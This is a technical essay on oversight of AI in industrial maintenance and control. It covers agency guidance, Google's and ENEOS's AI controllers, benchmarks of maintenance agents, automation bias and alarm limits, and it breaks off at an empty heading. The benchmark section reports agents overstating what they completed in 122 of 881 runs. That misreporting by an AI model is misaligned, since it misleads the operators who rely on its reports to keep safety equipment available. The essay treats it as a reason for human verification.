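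In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) classify AI in critical infrastructure by how people are involved. A person may approve each action, watch and step in when necessary, set the goals and limits in advance, or take no routine part. They recommend watching and stepping in for predictive maintenance, and approval for decisions with serious consequences. A work order for a pump can fall under either. Even if a plant lets the model open work orders that a planner can cancel, it should require approval for any order that leaves a reactor without a standby pump.

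### The joint guidance of December 2025

In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners of critical infrastructure to consider first whether an established technology would do the job without AI. The guidance is backed by nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active control needs more caution because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. Where AI changes the control logic, the plant should add points where a person must intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, another sensor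 or a change in the plant's state. If a learned controller sets pump speed, for example, the loss of pump B could be a trigger.

The word "limit" in the guidance is weaker than "forbid", and the example uses include small, pre-trained models in local controllers for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. An owner could therefore follow the guidance and still let AI act within fixed bounds, but would have to justify the decision.

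The agencies also tell owners to set thresholds for going back to a system without AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. They let each plant choose the numbers. At the reactor, engineers might suspend the vibration model after its third false alarm in a year, or as soon as a technician finds a badly worn bearing that it rated healthy. Staff can take over only if they still know how to do the work, so the agencies recommend training them to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. The weekly listening rounds give them this practice on the pumps.

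A fictional example in the guidance shows how an owner might decide whether to buy predictive maintenance for an industrial generator. The system should detect potential failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of a machine's productivity. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and alarms must give staff enough context to act on them.

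None of the three success measures concerns safety, and the example sets no target for missed failures. If the generator had four equally long outages a year, a system that prevented only one of them would still meet the downtime target. Such a system may be worth buying for a generator with a backup. For the reactor's pumps, an owner would need to add targets such as the number of days without a standby.

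The agencies' second example shows how to supervise a maintenance model that can read plant data but not change anything. Such a model still needs supervision because planners act on its recommendations. Statistical checks look for outliers in the downtime the model predicts, and operators see the results, ideally on the screens they already use. If the pump model usually recommends a day of downtime a month and suddenly recommends ten, the check would flag the model itself as suspect. The plant also timestamps and logs every input and output, and specialists regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses.

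The agencies are firmest about large language models, writing that because these can produce plausible but false answers, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies still see uses for them on business networks, but in maintenance, office work is hard to separate from safety decisions. For example, an agent that rearranges next month's work orders is making a safety decision if one of those orders is the inspection that keeps pump B available.

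### From advice to control in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI company, introduced software that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, and managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this arrangement cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%.

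The operators themselves pushed for the AI to have more autonomy. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators had learned useful habits from the software, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres.

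Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the AI picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. It discards any action whose outcome it cannot predict with confidence. The chosen settings go to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically makes a gradual switch to a neutral state. Operators can return to the conventional rules at any time.

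Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability. It reported savings of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with efficiency before AI control. Both figures are lower than the 40% from the advisory system, but the two comparisons may have used different sites and baselines, so the difference does not show how much the narrow range reduced savings. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe and dependable but do not say how often it broke a limit or an operator took over, so their figures are stronger evidence of energy savings than of safety.

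A later trial had a stronger design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests run with the building-equipment company Trane at a university campus and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, here low energy use. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran the cooling on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The team came from Google, DeepMind and Trane, so the trial was not independent, but comparing the two controllers under similar conditions is more convincing than comparing the new one with past performance.

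The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperatures. It could always keep to the limits on its actions. Keeping to the others depended on its predictions, and it sometimes broke them, about as often as the conventional controller did. The limits were also difficult to write down. Some combinations left the controller with no permitted action. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they could not list every such situation in advance. A similar omission at the reactor could be dangerous, for example if nobody thought to forbid slowing pump A while a technician was testing pump B.

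Luo and colleagues also found a fault that ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed. The conventional controller had kept many settings unchanged for months, so models trained on its records often learned to predict energy use from the other readings alone. Their predictions were accurate as long as the settings stayed the same. The team found this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. A controller for the cooling pumps would need the same test, because years of records at full speed contain almost no information about running at 60%.

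The trial's controller also retrained itself every day on the latest data. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows learning during operation only at level D, so a reactor's engineers would have to freeze each version and test it before use.

Researchers disagree about whether to call Google's original system reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed because there is no public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own core algorithm as similar to Google's. The approach has since spread. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reports that the algorithms were still adjusting Google's cooling that year, and that former Google engineers had founded a company, Phaidra, to sell similar control to industry. Phaidra now advertises autonomous control of cooling at the drug company Merck's largest manufacturing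 site. The data-centre operator Equinix uses adaptive AI controls at several sites. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) puts the saving at one site in Frankfurt at 900 megawatt-hours a year, or about 100 kilowatts on average, which is again the operator's own figure.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Chemical plants have more dangerous equipment than most data centres, and at least one has let AI control part of its process for years. ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan, using raw materials that include butadiene, a flammable gas. The plant purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, which separates substances by their boiling points. Two valves control the level of liquid in the column and how much waste heat it uses in place of steam. Conventional control had failed to balance the two, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

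ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa moved to AI control in stages, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the AI on it, so that it made its early mistakes there and not in the plant. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour and trained it further if they could not explain an action or see an energy benefit. For the next six months, the AI only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

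The AI controlled the valves directly only after that. Rules limited what it could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said the AI was never the only safety barrier.

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without an operator taking over or the product failing its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a production team member recalls that nervous operators phoned several times at first to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The team later came to trust the AI and learn from those moves. It keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target, and the team hopes to reach 2%.

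Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after nearly a year of testing, during which temperatures varied by about 40°C between seasons. The companies claim a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40% does not apply to the whole plant's steam use. By 2026, according to Sakura, the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems. All these results come from the vendor and the operator.

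The companies' accounts don't make clear which version of the model was running during each part of the four-year record, which a reviewer would need to know. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later account says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both statements could be true if they refer to different changes.

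The fallback is to switch off the AI and return the column to ordinary control, which always needed frequent help from operators to manage these two valves. The fallback therefore depends on people who may have had little practice since 2022. The plant could keep them ready by running the column by hand for a shift every few months, though this would use some extra steam.

### Language-model agents for maintenance

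In a language-model agent, a large language model plans a task and uses other software, such as a database or a forecasting tool, to carry it out. In maintenance, agents mostly help with supporting tasks. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, describe one that answers questions about the condition of building chillers and recommends work orders. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* finds that industrial agents coordinate work more than they control machines, and that few have reached production. In control rooms, language models currently work best as backup assistants, according to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026).

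Some agents are already in live use. Ultimo's *Industrial Maintenance Teams Get Digital Workers* (2026) announces agents for planners, technicians and safety managers, following a first agent for incident reports in July 2025. The agents take "non-disruptive" actions on their own and refer riskier decisions to a person. One customer, the Dutch door maker Berkvens, says the AI saves each team leader 30 to 60 minutes a day and matches the company's own analysis more than 95% of the time. Both figures are claims in a vendor's press release, and neither measures accidents. Buyers also need to know what counts as non-disruptive, because moving the inspection of pump B by a month disrupts nobody's work but could leave the reactor with a standby pump that does not start.

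Benchmarks show the mistakes in more detail. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 maintenance tasks based on four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre, with 11 years of work orders. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it could decide each step after seeing the last result, but only 38% when it had to plan every step in advance. In one task, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for a week in which the records show only zeros because the chiller was off. The right answer is that the data are insufficient, so producing a forecast counts as a failure.

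Patel and colleagues examined 881 runs and found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. So when an agent reports that a pump is ready, someone at the plant still has to check by starting it and reading the flow meter. Agents also failed to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and letting them ask questions raised one model's score from 59% to 66%.

The agent's results varied greatly with the type of equipment. A domain expert judged more than 90% of its answers correct on 42 tasks from a live production system, but it completed four of 15 tasks (26.7%) about faults in train compressors. Plant operators who see only the first result might expect far too much of the agent on an unfamiliar machine.

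Many errors came from poor data handling, and better software around the model can reduce them. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) put the benchmark's records into a database that stores how machines, sensors and faults relate to each other. GPT-4 only had to write a query, and the database did the searching and counting. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru sell such a database, but the result is plausible because language models are better at writing a query than at counting events across thousands of records.

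*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether agents can use specialised maintenance tools in 99 tasks on engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes and batteries. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the tasks with the tools and 25% without them. Most failures came from using the right tools in the wrong order. The benchmark contains no pumps, but in a maintenance plan for the reactor, that kind of error could mean isolating pump A before starting pump B. Performance fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when the agent had to apply what it knew about bearings to motors.

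Li and colleagues cite about 85% accuracy as the usual condition for letting such systems work unsupervised. That may be enough for drafting reports, but it would be a poor standard for safety decisions, since even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows no more than one failure in ten demands. On safety and compliance questions, the agent scored 90%, against 94% for human experts.

Newer models than those in either benchmark are now available, so today's agents would probably score higher. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) tested agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on building failure predictors instead of answering questions. They gave each agent data from some machines and two hours to write a program, then ran the program on machines or operating conditions the agent had never seen. Across 24 datasets, GPT-6 Astra's programs had on average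 43% less error than a simple baseline, more than twice the reduction achieved by the best automatic modelling software. Only six of 30 implementations of published methods did better than GPT-6 Astra's designs.

Yet 5 of its 58 programs were worse than the baseline, and the 43% average counts those as zero. When Chen and colleagues counted them as negative scores, the average fell to 34%. An engineer who asks an agent for a pump model should therefore compare it with a simple method on pumps left out of the training data, and keep the simple method if it performs better. The choice is harder for plants that cannot send data off site. Of two smaller models that can run on local computers, one failed to deliver a working program in 29% of its runs, and both produced far more programs that were worse than the baseline.

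### What the Takepoint survey found

In July, Nozomi Networks (2026) published a Takepoint Research survey on AI for the cybersecurity of operational technology. Its sponsors were the trade publication Industrial Cyber and two companies that sell security products for such systems, Nozomi and BlastWave. Among respondents, 5.0% had agentic AI in production for a security task, and another 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. The most common uses of AI were detecting threats (33.8%) and monitoring networks for anomalies (31.5%), both of which need only read access.

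Only 11.9% had drawn up and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect physical equipment, safety systems or continued operation. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

The survey covers security, so it doesn't measure how many plants use agents for maintenance. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents, and the sponsors benefit if readers worry about unprotected AI. The 11.9% may also include most of the companies that had agents in production, which would make the low figure less alarming. Still, a security agent that blocks network traffic can cut off a pump controller, so the agent's owner needs that map as much as a maintenance model's owner does.

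### The case for looser limits and the case against

Tight limits on a controller reduce the energy it can save. In a simple pipe loop, a pump's power falls roughly with the cube of its speed, so a controller that may slow the pump to 95% of full speed can save at most about 14% of the electricity, while one that may slow it to 80% can save nearly half. Requiring a person to carry out every recommendation adds work, as Google's operators found. Some tasks are also too fast for a person, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, for which Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation within predefined safety limits.

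Limits on AI autonomy can also keep people in dangerous places. The safety case for the reactor's cooling pumps depends on a technician who walks up to them every week to listen to the bearings. Sharma and Pursiainen describe robots that inspect pipelines, tanks and undersea equipment so that people do not have to. A robot with a microphone could make some of the listening rounds, provided the plant had shown that it detects worn bearings as reliably as the technician. The robot would need only read access to the pumps, so a plant can sometimes keep people away from a hazard without giving AI control of the process.

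The main argument for tight limits is that a good record in normal operation is weak evidence of how an AI will handle rare events. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI learns from past variation, whereas cascading failures often go beyond anything in the data. In new conditions, a system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The AI at Yokkaichi handled seasonal temperatures and daily changes in raw material well, but these are normal variation. The published results do not show how it would respond if a valve jammed while the steam supply failed. Handing control to an operator in a crisis does not fully solve the problem either, because, as Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge, people also reason worse under stress.

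How much an error-free record proves depends on its length. If serious errors occur at random, four years without one shows with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about 0.75 times a year (3 divided by 4). The learned pump controller is allowed to add at most 0.02 demands a year on the reactor's trip, and showing that in the same way would take 150 years without an error. With a fallback that works nine times in ten, the controller is allowed 0.2 errors a year, and 15 years would be enough. A more reliable fallback would shorten that further. The results from Google and Yokkaichi therefore support giving AI control within fixed bounds where independent protection exists, but not letting it act freely.

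Google planned to widen its limits as the technology matured. That is reasonable for cooling servers, but each step needs new evidence, because performance in one range is little guide to performance in the next. If the pump controller has spent two years between 95% and 100% of full speed, nobody has seen how it behaves at 80%. Before widening the bounds, the plant could test the new range in the stages used at Yokkaichi, first in simulation and then for months with the controller only advising operators.

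## Can human approval catch a model's mistakes?

The safety case for the pumps does not let the vibration model postpone a service. To avoid needless work, a plant might want to relax that rule and let a planner approve each delay the model recommends. That would be safe only if the planner rejected most of the model's wrong recommendations. In experiments, factory workers and radiologists rejected anywhere from about half to nearly all of the wrong AI answers.

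### A recommendation to keep pump A running

Suppose pump A is due for a service on Friday and the model recommends running it for another month. The data historian lost its link to the control room's system nine days ago and has repeated the last vibration reading, 2.1 millimetres per second, ever since. The bearing is wearing out, and the actual vibration has reached 5 millimetres per second. The fixed alarm in the pump's controller will not sound until it reaches 7.

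The planner first needs time to check the recommendation before rejecting it. Reading it takes ten seconds, but sending a technician to listen to the bearing might take twenty minutes. The plant can protect that time by having Friday's service go ahead unless someone approves the delay. If a busy planner does nothing, the plant may then carry out an unnecessary service, which is safer than delaying a necessary one.

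The planner also needs information from outside the model's own data. The trend on the planner's screen comes from the same historian as the model's data, so it agrees with the model. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that recommender systems often both gather and judge the information, leaving people only the final choice, and that people then tend to rely too much on the suggestion. A call to the control room would give the planner the real reading. A technician with a listening rod would also catch a faulty sensor, which the control room could not.

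The planner needs to know that this model cannot distinguish a broken data link from a steady pump. A general warning that AI can be wrong is little help here. A planner who knew about this weakness would find nine days of readings at exactly 2.1 suspicious, because real vibration always varies a little. The approval screen could list the model's known weaknesses, such as frozen readings, a recently replaced bearing or an unusual flow.

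Finally, the planner must have the authority to refuse. If refusals need a production manager's agreement and approvals don't, planners will learn to approve. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats rejecting the AI's output as the most basic form of intervention. In its example, an operator ignores an alert that a pump needs replacing, because she has a spare ready and wants to learn whether the prediction is right. At the reactor, the plant could lose a pump in that experiment. Refusing to postpone a service carries less risk, although the reactor still depends on pump B while technicians work on pump A.

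### How often people reject wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's suggestion replace one's own search for information and judgement. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) gives an example in which pilots chose an airport with or without help from an AI system. In one scenario, the system favoured Hanover but did not account for the heavy traffic there. One of eight pilots without the AI chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six, four and three out of eight with three different versions of the AI. The groups were small, and only the difference between one and six would be unlikely to arise by chance (about one time in 50).

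*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant factory evidence. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for defects, for a total of 9,600 assessments. An AI gave every image a quality score. Half of the experiment tested the score alone, and the other half added a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 X-ray images for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of faulty cases correctly identified and the share of sound cases correctly passed.

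| Result | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Correct AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Workers who saw only the AI's score would have done better by always agreeing with it, since the AI alone achieved 95.6% on the factory images. They caught most of its errors but also overruled many correct answers. A planner who refused every recommendation would catch all the model's mistakes, but the plant would get no use from the model.

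Suppose that twice a year the vibration model wrongly recommends postponing a service. Planners who overruled 96.9% of these recommendations would let one through about every 16 years, while planners who overruled 50.8% would let one through about every year. The planner's position is probably closer to the radiologists', because a worn bearing is hidden inside the pump, whereas a missing component is visible in a photograph. Neither experiment involved maintenance, and both lasted 35 minutes. A planner may be less alert after seeing fifty correct recommendations in a row.

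Experimental results on automation bias also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. That is encouraging for plants, but the survey also notes that tasks that involve predicting the future seem to increase the bias because they are harder. Estimating whether a bearing will last another month is one such task.

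*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes the evidence as mixed on whether time pressure makes people more dependent on advice. The planner still needs the twenty minutes, because without them the technician cannot reach the pump.

### Explanations can persuade as well as inform

The heatmaps helped factory workers reject wrong answers, but radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or similar examples often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones. It also reviews a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found that correct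 AI advice improved fault detection, but incorrect advice made it worse or had no effect, with or without explanations.

The explanation for the model's recommendation on pump A might read "vibration low and steady, bearing temperature normal". This would accurately describe the model's calculation but still mislead the planner, because the vibration data are nine days old. An explanation is more useful if it gives the planner something to check, such as when the reading last changed and when a technician last listened to the bearing.

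Correct advice from an AI can also help operators respond faster. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. One group had an AI that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover, while another had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In two simpler scenarios, both involving falling tank pressure, the AI group reacted and recovered faster. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between the groups in any scenario.

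In the hardest scenario, the cooling water failed and alarms flooded the screen. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field fixed the fault. The AI made almost no measurable difference. In a separate comparison of two groups without AI, the group with sorted and filtered alarms failed less often (p = 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). But that comparison involved 31 statistical tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Amazu and colleagues report p-values but not effect sizes. They also compared having advice with having none, which doesn't show whether operators would reject bad advice.

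### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

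Alarms made the problem harder to understand. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of them for five hours before the explosion. HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds, which two operators had to recognise and act on. Even an alarm that correctly identifies the problem is of little use when it arrives among so many others.

No AI was involved, but the operators needed the same things as the planner. They had wrong information about the valve, no overview to check it against and no time to investigate. If a model had added its own warnings during those 11 minutes, the operators would have had to pick them out from everything else on the screen.

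### How many alarms can a model add?

The main international standard for alarm systems in process plants is IEC 62682, which IEC (2022) issued in a second edition. Many plants also follow EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, which EEMUA (2024) has updated to a fourth edition. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles targets from these and a related American standard, in the editions then current:

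- In steady operation, each operator's console should average about one alarm every ten minutes. An average above two is poor.
- During an upset, there should be no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. More than that is an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five.
- The system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

The steady rate gives an operator about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, an operator can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple, yet thousands a day are common in chemical plants. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant. At Milford Haven, the final rate was about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes, even if the two operators divided them equally.

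One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The earlier calculation gave about three false alarms a day for a detector that judges a new reading every 30 seconds and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Fifty machines with such detectors would use up all 144, leaving no room for alarms from the process. At a rate of 1%, five machines would reach that limit. A model with the same 1% rate that judges each pump only once a month would raise about five false alarms a month across a fleet of 500 pumps.

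An upset can also overload operators even when the plant stays within the daily average. If a brief power dip changes the vibration of fifty machines at once and a quarter of the detectors respond, the model's alarms alone are enough to cause an alarm flood. Detectors trained on few upsets are especially likely to respond this way.

Most of the model's notices do not belong on the operator's alarm list. HSE expects every alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it. An operator can do little about a bearing that may fail in three weeks, which is a job for the maintenance planner. HSE's *Control systems* suggests logging events that do not merit an operator's attention, with a system for assessing their significance so that maintenance staff act in time. The pump notices could therefore go into a daily list for the planner, and the operator would keep the fixed alarm at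 7 millimetres per second.

Moving the notices to a planner helps only if the planner can deal with them. Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* (2026), an article by a security consultant, warns that people who receive too many alerts may start approving them automatically. This warning is an opinion, but it fits IChemE's observation that operators with a poor alarm system get used to ignoring alarms.

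### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each of the model's actions, watch the model with the power to stop it, or review its decisions afterwards. Each form of oversight becomes a formality when the process moves too fast for it.

| Form of oversight | Example | When it becomes nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A planner approves each postponed service | Requests arrive faster than the person can check them |
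| Supervising with a power to stop | An operator watches a learned controller vary the pump speed | Harm arrives before the person can notice, diagnose and act |
| Reviewing afterwards | An engineer examines last week's work orders | Harm arrives before the review, or there are too many decisions to examine |

If a proper check takes ten minutes, an operator with no other duties can do six an hour. Google's cooling system chooses new settings 12 times an hour, so checking them all would take two full-time operators. At Yokkaichi, where operators had adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, one person could have checked every recommendation but would have had little time for anything else. The Siemens workers needed only about five seconds per decision because everything they had to check was in the image. A planner who receives three pump recommendations a week has plenty of time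 to check them all.

Whether an operator can stop a mistake in time depends on how quickly it causes harm. In the worst case considered earlier, the reactor warms by 0.1°C per second. If the reactor runs at 100°C and an alarm sounds at 105°C, the operator has 150 seconds before the temperature reaches the 120°C trip limit. An operator who needs ten minutes would have enough time only if the reactor warmed by no more than 0.025°C per second. The learned pump controller therefore needs automatic checks and an automatic fallback, which an operator's stop button cannot replace. The button is still useful for slower problems, such as a controller that wears out the motors by changing their speed too often.

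Even with enough time, a supervisor may not know what the automation is doing. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Crews were sometimes unsure which system had authority over what, and too many alerts could hide the cues they needed. Malfunctioning automation could also speed events up, so that control passed to the crew late and abruptly. These cases show how supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because something had gone wrong in all of them.

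Reviewing decisions afterwards suits slow decisions that someone can still reverse. Suppose an engineer reviews postponed services every Monday and can arrange an inspection within two days. A wrong delay could go unnoticed for a week, so the review can be relied on only for bearings that will last at least nine more days. If a controller makes 288 decisions a day, an engineer who examines ten at random has about a 3.5% chance of including a particular bad one. The engineer would do better to examine the largest changes and the decisions made when sensors disagreed. The pumps will already have carried out any bad decision the engineer finds, although the review may prevent the next one.

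### When people lose the skill to disagree

Amazu and colleagues describe how operators in a highly automated plant may spend long periods only monitoring, then suddenly have to take over when the automation fails. They usually take over the hardest part of the work, which is also the part they have recently practised least.

The same can happen to the technicians. Suppose the running pump would fail once a year, and a technician on the weekly rounds would hear each failing bearing in time. If the model catches 60% of the faults first, the technician hears a failing bearing only about once every two and a half years. A new technician could work at the plant for two years without hearing one. The rounds would continue, and the safety case would still count them as a safeguard, even if the technicians could no longer recognize a failing bearing.

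Lost skill also makes people easier to persuade. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an earlier finding that less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. A technician who doubts his own hearing may likewise defer to a model that wrongly rates a bearing healthy. That finding compares novices with experienced staff, so it doesn't show how quickly an expert's skill fades. The Siemens and formaldehyde experiments were too short to measure that.

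### Testing the remedies

Of the remedies, an independent measurement has the clearest rationale. The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for automatic checkers applies to people too, since even a careful person cannot tell a sound bearing from a worn one if both give the same readings. The Siemens workers could compare every product with a picture of a sound one, which probably helped them catch so many errors, but the experiment does not show how much it helped because all of them had the picture. For pump A, the plant could require a technician to listen to the bearing within the two days before any approved delay.

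In shadow operation, the planner decides without seeing the model's recommendation, and the plant later compares the two. This shows how good each is alone, but it cannot reveal automation bias because the planner has no advice to follow. The plant can then show the planner the recommendation and allow a change to the decision. Counting changes from right to wrong would measure the bias directly. The aviation study made a related comparison by including pilots without AI. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the AI's advice for six months before it took control, but the published accounts do not give the number of bad recommendations they caught.

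Seeded test cases check whether people notice deliberate mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An engineer could take the records of a pump bearing that later failed and attach a false recommendation to run it for another month. If the planner approves it, the software stops the request before it changes any service date, and the engineer explains the test.

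Hunter and colleagues warn that live drills can cause real harm if nobody stops them in time, and they recommend a separate training environment where the risk is too high. A control room during an upset is clearly too risky for live drills. Drills can also damage morale or make people reject good advice. The paper is a proposal, and it leaves future experiments to test whether the benefits of drills outweigh their drawbacks.

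A plant would need many seeded cases before it could rely on the results. As with the weld inspections, it takes 29 successes out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that the planner catches at least nine in ten mistakes. At one case a month, that is almost two and a half years. HSE's typical figure of one failure in ten applies to operators responding to an alarm, ideally with a simple written response, and judging a recommendation is a less clearly defined task. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any alarm that reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, together with the operator's response, as part of a safety instrumented system. Until the plant has its own results, the risk estimate should assume that the planner catches none of the model's mistakes, which means keeping the fixed service dates.

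Recording reasons takes little effort, but none of these experiments tested whether it improves decisions. Planners under pressure could write "model OK" every time, so the form should require a fact that did not come from the model, such as "listened to the bearing at 10:20, no rumble". *Intervenability as a Design Requirement* suggests that the AI could respond to a rejection by asking the user to propose changes to its data or rules. But if only rejections lead to extra questions, accepting becomes easier, so the plant should require as much detail when the planner accepts.

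Drills without the model address the loss of skill, but none of these experiments tested them either, so the plant would have to measure the benefit itself. Every three months, technicians could listen to recordings of healthy and worn bearings without seeing the model's scores, and the plant could track the share they identify correctly. If that share falls, the listening rounds no longer provide the protection the safety case assumes, even if every round takes place on time.

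## Can a model's predictions justify testing safety equipment less often?

The safety case for the pumps does not let the planning software change the dates of safety tests. This rule costs money because testing the valve that shuts off the reactor's feed usually means stopping production. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, quotes a downtime cost of about £17,000 an hour for a process plant, so a four-hour test costs about £68,000. If a model could show that the valve was healthy, the plant might test it every three years instead of every year. Whether that is safe depends on how many of the valve's hidden faults the model would detect, and few plants have enough failures to measure this.

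### How a safety valve fails unnoticed

The trip valve may stay open for months or years while the feed flows through it. In a common design, an electrical signal holds a small solenoid valve in position, which keeps compressed air in the actuator. The air keeps a spring compressed. When the trip removes the signal, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. A broken wire shuts off the feed at once, so the fault is obvious. But a blocked air exhaust, a weak spring or a seized valve has no effect until the valve has to close.

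Sensors can also have hidden faults, such as sticking at a normal reading. However, modern sensors and safety controllers can detect and report many of their own faults, while shutdown valves usually cannot.

A proof test reveals hidden faults by making the safety function act. Technicians simulate a high temperature, check that the valve closes fully and in time, and repair anything that fails. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden failure keeps growing until someone finds and repairs it.

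### The average chance of failure on demand

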